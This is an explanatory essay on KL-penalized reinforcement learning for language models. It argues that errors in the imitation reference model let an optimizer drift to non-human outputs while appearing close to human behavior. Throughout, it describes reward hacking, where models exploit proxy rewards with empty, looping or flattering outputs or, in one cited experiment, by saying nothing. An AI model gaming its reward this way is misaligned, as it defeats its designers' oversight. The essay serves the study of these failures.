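# How optimizers exploit errors in the human-imitation model that is meant to restrain them

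## How does an imitation model keep an optimizer close to human behavior?

KL regularization is a way to train a system to earn reward while keeping it close to a second, fixed model. For language models, the fixed model is usually an imitation model, which has learned from records of human behavior to predict what a person would do next. Developers add this restraint because the reward is nearly always an imperfect measure of what they want, and a system that pursues it without limit tends to learn useless behavior that scores well. The method relies on the imitation model predicting people accurately, so the restraint is weak where the model gives too much probability to something no person would do.

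### From predicting text to acting

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large collection of writing, mostly by people, adjusting it to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage, and drawing tokens one at a time from the predictions produces new text.

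The imitation model is also a policy, which in reinforcement learning (training by reward) means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explains that, for a given beginning of a text, x, the model's probabilities for the possible continuations y are a policy for responding to x.

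Such a policy imitates people quite literally. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives a model a Reddit thread with each comment labeled by its writer's username, and ends the text with one more username and a colon, without any instruction. The most likely continuation is that user's next comment, so the model writes one. A model that imitates web text is not necessarily helpful, though. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has had only this kind of training, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It writes George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009, like the text of a badly scraped web page.

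An imitation model resembles people, but only roughly. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares models before and after further training as simulators of survey respondents, cites earlier work in which models without that training came closer to the spread of human answers. It also cites work in which models' responses changed with the order and labeling of the options.

### Why a reward needs a restraint

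Developers commonly turn an imitator into a useful assistant by training it on human judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people pick the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict which summary a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

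The reward model's score is a proxy reward, meaning that training raises it as a stand-in for what the designers want. Reward hacking is scoring high on the proxy without doing what the designers want. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help nobody, and repeated rare tokens that raise the score through some quirk of the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices and optimized language models against those proxies. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward stayed above it.

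A flawed proxy is only one reason for a restraint. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that plain reward maximization puts all probability on the single best response to each situation. Even with a perfect reward, a model that once gave varied responses to a situation would therefore give the same one every time.

### Three distributions and one measure of distance

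Three probability distributions need names:

- H, the human policy, is the true distribution of what people do or write in a given situation.
- B, the reference policy, is the trained imitation model that stands in for H.
- π, the optimized policy, is the system that training pushes toward reward while a restraint holds it near B.

The usual measure of how far π has moved from B is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

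KL(π||B) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / B(y) ), summed over all outputs y

The KL divergence of π from B is the average, over the outputs that π produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under π to its probability under B. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

If B produces some kind of output with probability p, then a π that produces that kind every time has a KL of at least −ln p nats from B. This minimum is 0.69 nats for something B does half the time and 6.9 for something it does once in a thousand tries. With 10 nats, π can always produce a kind of output that B produces about once in 22,000 tries. Gao and colleagues also studied a simpler optimizer, which draws n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL is ln n − (n−1)/n, so the best of 1,000 is about 6 nats from the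 original model and the best of 60,000 is about 10.

The order of the arguments in KL(π||B) matters. The divergence is large when π often does what B almost never does, and infinite when π does anything to which B gives probability zero. But it can be as low as 0.69 nats when π avoids outcomes that make up half of B's probability. This asymmetry makes the measure attractive for safety. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a limit on total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes) behaves much worse. Under that limit, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even if the reference policy perfectly copies a trustworthy person.

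If an outcome is unlikely but possible under B, the constraint only limits how probable the policy can make it. A policy allowed 1 nat of KL divergence from B can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to at most about 6 percent, which is still high if the event is a catastrophe.

### The objective and its optimum

The standard objective subtracts the KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the expected reward:

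J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π||B), with y drawn from π

The penalty coefficient sets how much reward the optimizer must gain for each nat of departure from the imitation model to be worthwhile. This kind of penalty is older than chat assistants. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the next note in melodies and kept a frozen copy of it. They then trained the network further, with rewards based on rules of music theory and a penalty for diverging from the frozen copy. They used both because hand-written rewards often cannot be fully trusted, and training on data alone produced wandering tunes. Ziegler and colleagues applied the same penalty to a language model, with a reward learned from people. Lambert describes it as the most popular way to regularize this kind of training as of 2026, though some developers now train without it.

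The objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = B(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π||π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. π* is the reference B with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with B as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under B, and an output with zero probability under B stays at zero however high its reward.

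An example with two possible outputs shows what β does. A user asks for an opinion on a poem, and the model can reply with an ordinary comment or wild praise. B gives the comment a probability of 0.999 and the praise 0.001. The proxy reward is 0 for the comment and 1 for the praise.

| β | Factor applied to the praise, exp(1/β) | Probability of praise under π* | KL(π*‖B) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
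| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 12.9% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 95.7% | 6.43 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 6.91 |

The policy hardly changes at β = 1 but praises nearly every poem at β = 0.1. The switch happens near β = 0.145. As listed above, forcing the praise adds 6.9 nats of divergence from B, and each nat subtracts β from the reward. The praise itself adds 1, so forcing it gives a net gain once 6.9 × β falls below 1. The change is abrupt enough that halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns occasional praise into near-constant praise. The starting probability matters just as much as β. If B had given the praise one chance in a million, the policy would have praised only about 2 percent of poems at β = 0.1.

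### Penalties, budgets and the length of an episode

Developers can either optimize the objective above with a chosen β (a KL penalty) or maximize reward subject to a cap, KL(π||B) ≤ K (a KL budget). For a fixed reward function, the two are closely related. In the poem example, a budget of 0.51 nats leads to the same policy as β = 0.2.

A fixed penalty and a fixed budget give different results when the reward grows. If praise earned 2 instead of 1, the optimum at β = 0.2 would jump to 95.7 percent praise, because the reward and the penalty enter the formula only as the ratio r/β. Under a budget of 0.51 nats, it would stay at 12.9 percent. Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem with a fixed penalty. Once their agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They switched to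 a budget, built into the network so that the agent could not exceed it.

Ziegler and colleagues fixed β, the weight on the KL penalty, for their summarization tasks, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In other experiments, the same β led to quite different KL from run to run, so they adjusted β by at most 2 percent per step to bring the KL to a target of 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text.

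*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes an idealized case in which the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the imitation model can then gain at most σ·√(2K) in true reward, so 2 nats allow a gain of at most 2σ, and a gain of 4σ takes at least 8 nats. The number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, M, sets a second ceiling, which grows only with the square root of log M. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget in proportion to log M, since any KL beyond that mostly gives the optimizer room to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Their predicted curve closely fit their experiments, although, as in the work of Gao and colleagues, the preferences came from a large reward model rather than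 from people.

Neither form of restraint makes the reward more accurate. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward at a given KL stayed the same, and the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty controls how far the policy moves from the imitation model, while the reward still determines the direction.

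The KL of a whole episode (one complete response, conversation or task) is the expected sum of the KL at each token, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reports often give the average per token, which can make a large total look small. An average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, enough to force an event that has one chance in 5 × 10²¹ under B. The optimizer also doesn't have to spread the KL evenly. A policy with 10 nats for an episode can use nearly all of them on the first few tokens to steer into a kind of text that B would rarely have started, then follow B's predictions from there with almost no further KL. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to think in terms of the total.

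### Closeness to which policy?

Designers hope the restraint will keep the optimizer close to human behavior. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL term to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was reliable. In the style tasks, human labelers judged only the style of a continuation, so the researchers also relied on the KL term to encourage coherence and relevance to the story. Everything else that makes a passage read like human writing had to come from the imitation model, B.

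The penalty uses B in place of H because nobody can compute KL(π||H). That would require knowing how likely a person is to write a particular reply in a particular situation, and for most situations the record holds one reply or none, whereas a trained model returns a probability for any string. In practice, developers often train the raw predictor further on example answers before using it as B. Lambert notes that the reference model is most often of this kind, and Gao and colleagues trained theirs on demonstrations that people had written. H then means the behavior of those demonstrators, and B is an estimate of it from a limited set of examples.

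Training brings B toward H by lowering KL(H||B). Lambert shows that the ordinary imitation loss equals this divergence plus a constant. But KL(H||B) is an average over what people do, so it only weakly constrains the probability B gives to outputs that people never produce. The penalty limits KL(π||B), an average over what the optimized policy does. Cohen and colleagues prove that both divergences can be arbitrarily small while KL(π||H), the one the designers care about, is infinite.

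## Why can an optimizer stay close to the imitation model and still be far from people?

The KL penalty keeps the optimized policy π near the imitation model B, but designers want π to be near H, the way people actually behave. These two distances differ by a single term, which can be very large even when B predicts people almost perfectly, because training corrects B's errors on outputs that people produce, and the optimizer can move to outputs that people don't produce.

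### The difference between the two distances

The distance designers want to limit is KL(π||H). Multiplying and dividing by B(y) inside its logarithm splits it into two parts:

ln( π(y)/H(y) ) = ln( π(y)/B(y) ) + ln( B(y)/H(y) )

Averaging both sides over the outputs of π gives

KL(π||H) = KL(π||B) + the average under π of ln( B(y)/H(y) )

The penalty acts only on KL(π||B). The other quantity, ln(B(y)/H(y)), is the reference error of the output y. It is positive when the imitation model B gives y more probability than people do and negative when it gives less. If B gives y ten times the probability that people do, the reference error is about 2.3 nats.

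The average reference error weights each output by how often π produces it, and the optimizer controls π. Checking B against human writing gives a very different average. If π equals H, the left side is zero, so the average reference error is −KL(H||B), which is never positive. B therefore looks slightly too cautious on average on text that people write, whatever it does elsewhere.

Training code cannot include the reference error because nobody knows H. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the penalty at each token as β times the difference between the token's log probabilities under π and under the reference, B. If B assigns an output too high a probability, the estimate is too low by β times the error in log probability, and the optimizer treats the output as more human than it is.

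### Why imitation training leaves the errors in place

Imitation training lowers KL(H||B), which is an average over what people do, so an output that people never produce affects the loss only indirectly. Because probabilities add up to one, any probability the imitation model B gives to such outputs leaves less for the outputs people do produce.

A simple example gives the sizes involved. Suppose that

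B = (1−ε)·H + ε·J

where J is a distribution over junk, meaning outputs that no person would ever produce, and ε is 0.001. One response in a thousand from this model is junk, and the rest are exactly what people would write. Every human output has 0.999 of its true probability, so KL(H||B) is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats per response. For a response of 500 tokens, that is two millionths of a nat per token. Training would have to detect a difference this small in order to remove the junk.

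The table gives the same calculation for other values of ε. The last column is −ln ε, the KL divergence from B of a policy that produces only junk.

| Share of junk in B (ε) | Training loss due to the junk, in nats per response | KL from B of a policy that produces only junk, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

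Cutting the imitation model's junk from one response in a thousand to one in a million makes the training loss from junk a thousand times smaller, but it only doubles the KL an optimizer needs to produce junk every time. Better imitation therefore raises the required KL slowly, while the training signal for removing the remaining junk gets weaker.

The 0.99 row comes from an older argument about image models. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) considered a mixture of 1 percent excellent model and 99 percent noise. Its samples are almost all noise, yet its loss on real images is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, worse than the excellent model's. Losses on images of 32 by 32 pixels can differ by thousands of nats between models, so a gap of 4.6 would be hard to notice. They add that the mixture could still do well at tasks such as filling in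 the missing part of a picture, because the real pixels rule out the noise. This protection fails against an optimizer, which can choose outputs that only the noise part would produce.

The loss penalizes the opposite mistake much more heavily. If people do something once in a thousand times and B gives it zero probability, the loss is infinite. A predictor that is unsure should therefore hedge. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that people never answer a certain question with an empty message, and gives a 1 percent chance that they do so a tenth of the time. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average of the two, 0.001. If people in fact never do it, the predictor has reached exactly the ε of the example through sound reasoning. Cohen and colleagues make this point about an idealized Bayesian imitator, which must give real probability to actions the demonstrator would never take,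 because in a new situation it doesn't know enough to exclude them.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, use the same kind of mixture to describe language models. They treat the model's prediction for the next word as the true distribution blended with a small amount of a nearly uniform one. They attribute this blend to hedging, because a model that reads its training text only once meets new text at every step and does better if it keeps some probability on every word. They call this an idealized assumption, and the nearly uniform part is a simplification, since real models overrate some kinds of non-human text far more than others.

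They also show how one unlikely word can turn a whole response into nonsense. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from a large body of text. Hewitt and colleagues mixed a uniform distribution into such a model and sampled from the mixture. The text stayed locally coherent until the sampler drew a word that had never followed the previous four. The model had no counts for the new context, so the rest was nonsense.

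A different training objective could remove much of the junk if H were known. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, tested this in artificial languages with rules they wrote. In one 20-word language, the rules forbade 90 percent of the possible steps from one word to the next. A model trained as usual on KL(H||B) gave a forbidden step an average probability of 0.00009. Training instead on KL(B||H), which averages over what the model does, lowered this to 0.0000015, about 60 times less. But that model was a much worse match for the language as a whole, because a model can score well on KL(B||H) while leaving out much of what people do. For real text, where H is unknown, nobody can compute KL(B||H), so they had to use an approximation.

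### How the optimizer reaches the junk

In the example with ε = 0.001, a policy that always produces junk, in the proportions given by J, has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from B and an infinite one from H. With a KL budget of 1 nat, junk can still make up about 22 percent of the outputs, and with 2.8 nats it can make up half.

With a penalty instead of a budget, the share of junk depends on the reward. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on training image generators, rewrite the formula for the optimum as a ratio: the odds of one output against another are their odds under B multiplied by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward. Suppose every human output earns the same reward and every piece of junk earns Δ more. The odds of junk against human text are then

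(0.001/0.999) · exp(Δ/β)

which reaches one when Δ/β is ln 999, or 6.9. At β = 0.1, junk takes over half of the outputs once it scores 0.69 more than human text. If the penalty used H, the odds would be zero at any reward.

In reality human outputs earn different rewards, and the optimizer can also raise its score by choosing the better ones, which gives some protection against junk. If the rewards of human outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then using 6.9 nats to select among them raises the reward by at most σ·√(2 × 6.9), or 3.7σ, by the formula that Aouad and colleagues used for true reward. Junk that scores less than 3.7σ above the average human output therefore stays in the minority at every value of β. If it scores higher than that, it becomes the majority over some range of β. So the protection works when the reward model slightly overrates junk, but not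 when it greatly overrates it. The calculation also assumes that human rewards have no maximum, as in a normal distribution. If they do have one, any junk that scores above it will become the majority at a small enough β.

Errors in B also weaken other restraints computed from it. In the example, a cap of 1,000 on the ratio π(y)/B(y) still allows π to produce only junk. Quantilization, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of B's outputs, imposes a cap of this kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists how to obtain a trusted distribution for quantilization as an open problem. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio itself instead of its logarithm and so penalizes outputs that are rare under B more heavily. In the example, a policy that produces only junk has a χ² divergence of 999 from B, compared with a KL divergence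 of 6.9, but the penalty is still finite even though no person would produce the junk.

### Two small distances do not add up

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. If the same rule applied here, designers could conclude that π is close to H, because training makes B close to H and the penalty keeps π close to B.

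KL(π||H) can be infinite however small KL(π||B) and KL(H||B) are. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a biased coin. Suppose the limit on both of the smaller divergences is 0.01 nats. The trusted person H never produces heads, the imitation model B produces heads with probability 0.005, and π is an exact copy of B. Then KL(π||B) is zero and KL(H||B) is −ln 0.995, about 0.005 nats, so both are within the limit. But KL(π||H) is infinite, because π sometimes produces heads and H never does. The same construction works for any positive limit if the probability of heads is half the limit, or one half when the limit is above 1.

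The policy in the proof earns no reward and doesn't optimize anything. It is as far from the person as the imitation model is, and it produces heads only once in 200 tosses. The practical danger comes when heads earns a reward, because a policy allowed to diverge from the imitation model by 5.3 nats could then produce heads every time.

The conclusion hardly changes if the distance from people is finite rather than infinite. A person could conceivably type anything, so suppose that people produce the junk in the example with a total probability of one in a trillion. The reference error on junk is then ln(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 20.7 nats. A policy that produces only junk has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from B and 27.6 nats from H, so it is four times as far from people as the penalty indicates.

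Weaker versions of the triangle inequality do exist, and each needs information about B that imitation training doesn't supply. A bound in *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017), a paper on protecting personal data, implies that KL(π||H) is at most KL(π||B) plus the largest reference error on any output. For the one-in-a-trillion example this gives 6.9 + 20.7 = 27.6 nats, which is exactly right. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) gives another:

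KL(π||H) ≤ 2·KL(π||B) + ln( 1 + χ²(B||H) )

Here the χ² divergence is about a million, its logarithm is 13.8, and the bound is again 27.6 nats. Both bounds are useful if someone can show that B never overrates anything by much, but nobody can check that for every possible text.

The shape of the distributions also matters. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026) proves that if KL(π||B) and KL(B||H) are small and all three distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), KL(π||H) is also small. For example, if the first two are both 0.01 nats, KL(π||H) is at most about 0.04. A Gaussian has a single peak and cannot have a separate lump of probability far from it, as B does in the example. The result may therefore help with robots, whose actions are often modeled as Gaussian. It is of little use for language, where the distribution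 over responses can have any number of separate lumps. Even for Gaussians, the bound requires a small KL(B||H), whereas training lowers KL(H||B).

### Which combinations of errors cause harm

The reward and the reference can each be right or wrong about junk. The standard explanation of the KL penalty covers only the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, takes the reference as given.

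The table shows how much of the optimized policy's output is junk for each combination in the running example. Human text gets a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. Junk gets −1 if the reward is correct and +1 if it is mistaken.

| | Reference right (ε = 0) | Reference wrong (ε = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward right about junk (−1) | none | about 1 in 22 million |
| Reward wrong about junk (+1) | none | 95.7% |

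The optimizer's output becomes mostly junk only when the reward and the reference model B are wrong about the same outputs. A correct reward makes junk even rarer than it was under B, and no reward can make the optimizer produce junk if B is correct.

A correct reference does not prevent every kind of harm, though. When B equals H, the reference error is zero, so π is as close to people as the penalty indicates. But people sometimes flatter, lie or write long, empty answers, and a mistaken reward can make these habits much more common in π. Cohen and colleagues ask only that the trusted policy avoid the particular outcomes that designers fear.

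In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how much damage errors in the reward can do, without assuming any errors in the reference model. If extreme reward errors are very rare (light-tailed), loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. If they are more common (heavy-tailed), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future rewards may not be.

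When only the reference is wrong, the reward doesn't push the optimizer toward bad outputs, and the harm is mostly lost performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) concludes that a penalized policy can come close to the best true performance if either the reference or the proxy reward is good enough.

The two failures this method guards against are not independent, so it is less robust than it sounds. He and colleagues point out that a reward model is accurate only within its training data. Outputs that nobody has ever produced are mostly missing from both that data and the imitation model's data, so neither kind of training corrects the errors there.

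The optimizer doesn't need the two errors to coincide often. Suppose the reward model overrates only 1 percent of junk, weighted by its probability under B. Those outputs have a total probability of 0.00001 under B, so a policy that produces only them is 11.5 nats from B, compared with 6.9 for junk in general. The KL limit on a long response can easily allow the extra 4.6 nats. Training may not find these outputs, but it found one in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where an agent playing a teacher, rewarded for the positive tone of a student's replies, learned to say nothing.

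### When the imitation model underrates good behavior

B can also give a human response too little probability. Suppose people give a blunt but correct answer to some question 1 percent of the time, and B gives it a probability of one in a million. If π always gives that answer, it is 4.6 nats from H but 13.8 nats from B. The penalty then discourages a human response as if people almost never gave it.

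Training strongly penalizes this error where it has data. Underrating the blunt answer this much adds about 0.09 nats to the loss, roughly 90 times as much as the junk does. But training can't correct the error in situations that the human data doesn't cover. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found a severe case in simulated robots. Their imitation model was a neural network that predicted a Gaussian distribution over actions. The variance collapsed toward zero in situations far from the demonstrations, so the network was most certain where it should have been least certain, because it had no evidence there about what the expert would do.

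The KL divergence between two Gaussians includes the squared difference between their means divided by twice the reference's variance. If a policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its average action is 0.5 away from the reference's, the divergence is 12.5 nats when the reference's standard deviation is also 0.1, but about 1,300 nats when it is 0.01. Rudner and colleagues show that the training signal also grows sharply as the reference's variance shrinks, which made learning slow and unstable and pulled the robot toward the reference's poor guesses. They argue that setting a minimum variance would stop this growth but not the pull toward those guesses.

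He and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in image generation. Outputs with the same reward keep the ratio they had under B, so a good image to which B assigns too little probability stays rare after training. In the language example, if the blunt answer and the junk earn the same reward, the optimized policy produces junk a thousand times as often as the blunt answer, whatever the value of β.

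Designers who notice that the penalty is holding back good behavior will naturally lower β. The blunt answer needs a reward advantage of 13.8 × β over ordinary text to make up half of the outputs, while the junk needs only 6.9 × β. So as β falls, junk with the same reward becomes common before the good answer does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes this dilemma more generally. Staying close to a weak reference limits how good the policy can become, but weakening the penalty lets the policy exploit mistakes in the reward.

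## Which non-human outputs do language models rate as too likely?

The previous section assumed that the model rates junk as too likely. Real language models sometimes write broken sentences, endless loops or nothing, but that alone doesn't show that they rate such text as too likely. The reference error compares B with H, and nobody can compute H for a human language. Most researchers have therefore measured something easier, such as which output a model ranks first or how often it repeats itself. One group measured the error itself by replacing people with a model whose probabilities they could look up.

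### A language with known probabilities

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a medium-sized GPT-2 (a language model design that OpenAI published in 2019) on 1.5 million sentences from web pages. They used this model as a generator and treated its output as a language, so that they could compute the true probability of any string. They trained new models on a million sentences sampled from the generator, then scored 500,000 further sentences under both the new models and the generator. They measured error as the log probability under the new model minus the log probability under the generator, which is the reference error with the generator in the role of H.

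The new models underrated most of the further sentences. Any imperfect imitation model must do this on average, so the pattern of the errors is more informative. The underrating was worst for the rarest sentences. After about five passes through the data, the models gave sentences from the training set almost exactly the right probability, however rare they were, but still underrated unseen sentences. They did not overrate the most common sentences, so the missing probability must have gone to other outputs.

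LeBrun and colleagues tested whether a language model gives damaged text too much probability. They altered each of the 500,000 test sentences 30 times in a row, each time swapping two tokens or deleting, inserting or replacing one at random, which produced 15 million strings. The trained model gave lightly damaged sentences about the right probability but overrated heavily damaged ones. It also overrated strings of random tokens, which averaged about ten tokens in length. The model underrated rare but well-formed sentences, even when their true probability was the same as that of scrambled strings it overrated.

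In a further experiment, the models trained on 30 million sentences, 30 times the original amount, with 500,000 new ones in each round. The underrating shrank at first and then leveled off. The model that overrated the damaged strings was one of these, so it still had that error despite the extra data.

LeBrun and colleagues also made four versions of the language by changing the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. Models learned the more varied versions more accurately. The researchers conclude that language models spread their probability too evenly over the possible strings, as Hewitt and colleagues assumed in their idealized account.

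Nobody knows how closely an artificial language like this resembles a human one. The researchers suspect that theirs has less structure, and some of its sentences are odd, such as one in which a woman named Susan travels with her husband, Elizabeth. They suggest that their test was easier than the real task because models seemed to learn less structured languages more easily, and because the generator and most of the learners had the same design, unlike people and GPT-2. On the other hand, the experiments used small models and little data by current standards. The result is therefore better evidence about the direction of the errors than about their size in a current system.

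LeBrun and colleagues also report errors for individual strings, not the total probability of all ill-formed text (ε in the earlier example). The difference affects which reward errors an optimizer can exploit. Suppose B has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and gives a total probability of 1 percent to random ten-token strings, spread evenly. A policy that always writes a random string, chosen uniformly, is then 4.6 nats from B. A policy that always writes the same string is about 113 nats from B, because that string has only a tiny share of the 1 percent. Gibberish is therefore useful to an optimizer if the reward model overrates gibberish in general, but not if it overrates only one strange string.

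### The most probable output and the overrated output

Unlike a single piece of gibberish, a single looping or empty output can have a fairly high probability. Researchers often found such outputs by searching for the text that a model rates most likely. A bizarre result from such a search is not necessarily overrated.

Consider a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, and toss it 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads.

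| Outcome of 100 tosses | Probability | KL needed to produce it every time, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 51.1 |
| One particular sequence with 60 heads | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 67.3 |
| Any sequence with exactly 60 heads | 8.1% | 2.5 |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a sequence of 100 heads is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But nobody is likely to ever see it, because there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100. Someone who ran a billion sets of 100 tosses every second would wait about 485,000 years for it on average.

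A model that predicts this coin perfectly also ranks 100 heads first, and its reference error there is zero. A bad model might give 100 heads a probability of one in a thousand, which is a reference error of 44 nats. An optimizer could then produce that sequence every time with a divergence from the model of only 6.9 nats instead of 51. Both models rank the same output first, so finding that output doesn't show which model is bad. An overrated output, such as a scrambled sentence, can also still be very improbable.

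### Human text and the text that search finds

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) made the best-known comparison of model text with human text in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large, which has about 760 million parameters, the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Beam search, as used here, keeps the 16 most probable partial texts and extends them all at each step. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

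They then measured the perplexity of each kind of text under the same model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average number of nats per token, so a lower value means more predictable text. They also counted the passages that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase occurring at least three times in a row. The table adds a conversion of each perplexity to nats per token.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Nats per token | Passages ending in a loop |
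|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 2.5 | 0.28% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.4 | 28.94% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 0.4 | 73.66% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 3.1 | 0.22% |

Human text is about 2.1 nats per token less probable than the text that beam search finds, a gap of more than 200 nats over 100 tokens. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that human text is not the most probable text, and suggest that this is a property of human language. People avoid stating the obvious, so they rarely write long runs of predictable words.

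This gap would exist even if the model were perfect, just as 100 heads in a row is more probable than any typical sequence from a coin biased toward heads. The search results therefore show that GPT-2 gives loops a high probability, but not that this probability is too high.

Plain sampling gives a fairer test. If B equaled H, text sampled from the model would have the same perplexity as human text, apart from chance. The perplexity of GPT-2's samples was almost twice as high, so GPT-2 wrote words that it rated as improbable more often than people did. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens at each step, each with a low probability but with too high a combined probability. One sampled passage, about stranded whales, mentions a nonexistent animal called an "umidauda".

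A small error of this kind at each token becomes a large one over a response. If the chance of drawing an unsuitable token is one in a thousand at each step, a passage of 200 tokens has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, and a response of 1,000 tokens has a 63 percent chance. An optimizer could put such a token in every 1,000-token response with a KL divergence of only about half a nat. Users of finished products rarely see these errors, because the software usually excludes the least probable tokens when it generates text. But the standard KL penalty uses the model's full probabilities, including those of the excluded tokens.

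The last column of the table shows that plain sampling produced loops in 0.22 percent of passages, slightly less often than people did, a difference of about three passages in 5,000. By this count, GPT-2 did not overrate loops. A policy that always ended in a loop would be about 6.1 nats from GPT-2 and about 5.9 nats from the human text. But the count doesn't separate endless loops from song choruses or repetitive lists, so GPT-2 may still have overrated the kinds of loop that people never write.

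### Empty translations

Machine translation gives a clearer case, because human translators almost never return an empty translation. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes two causes of bad output, search errors, in which the software fails to find the highest-scoring translation, and model errors, in which the model scores a worse translation above a better one.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated the two kinds of error with a search that is guaranteed to find the top-scoring translation. It first runs an ordinary beam search to get a good complete translation, then explores the other possibilities one branch at a time. Adding words can only lower a partial translation's probability, so the program can abandon a branch as soon as its score drops below that of the best complete translation so far.

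They ran this search on a standard English–German test set with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Ordinary beam search missed the top-scoring translation for most sentences, even with a beam of 100. For more than half of the sentences, the top-scoring translation was empty. They attributed this to a bias toward short translations, and concluded that translation systems worked only because their search made the right number of mistakes.

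In the survey's own data, the quality of an English–German system's output, measured by overlap with human translations, peaked at a beam size of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short. Beam search is a simple optimizer whose reward is the model's own probability. Strengthening it past that point made the translations worse, much as the gold reward fell when Gao and colleagues optimized too hard against a proxy.

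In one example from *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), an exact search found the ten highest-scoring German translations of an English sentence. The empty translation ranked first, and the best one ranked tenth. Two others were much shorter than the rest.

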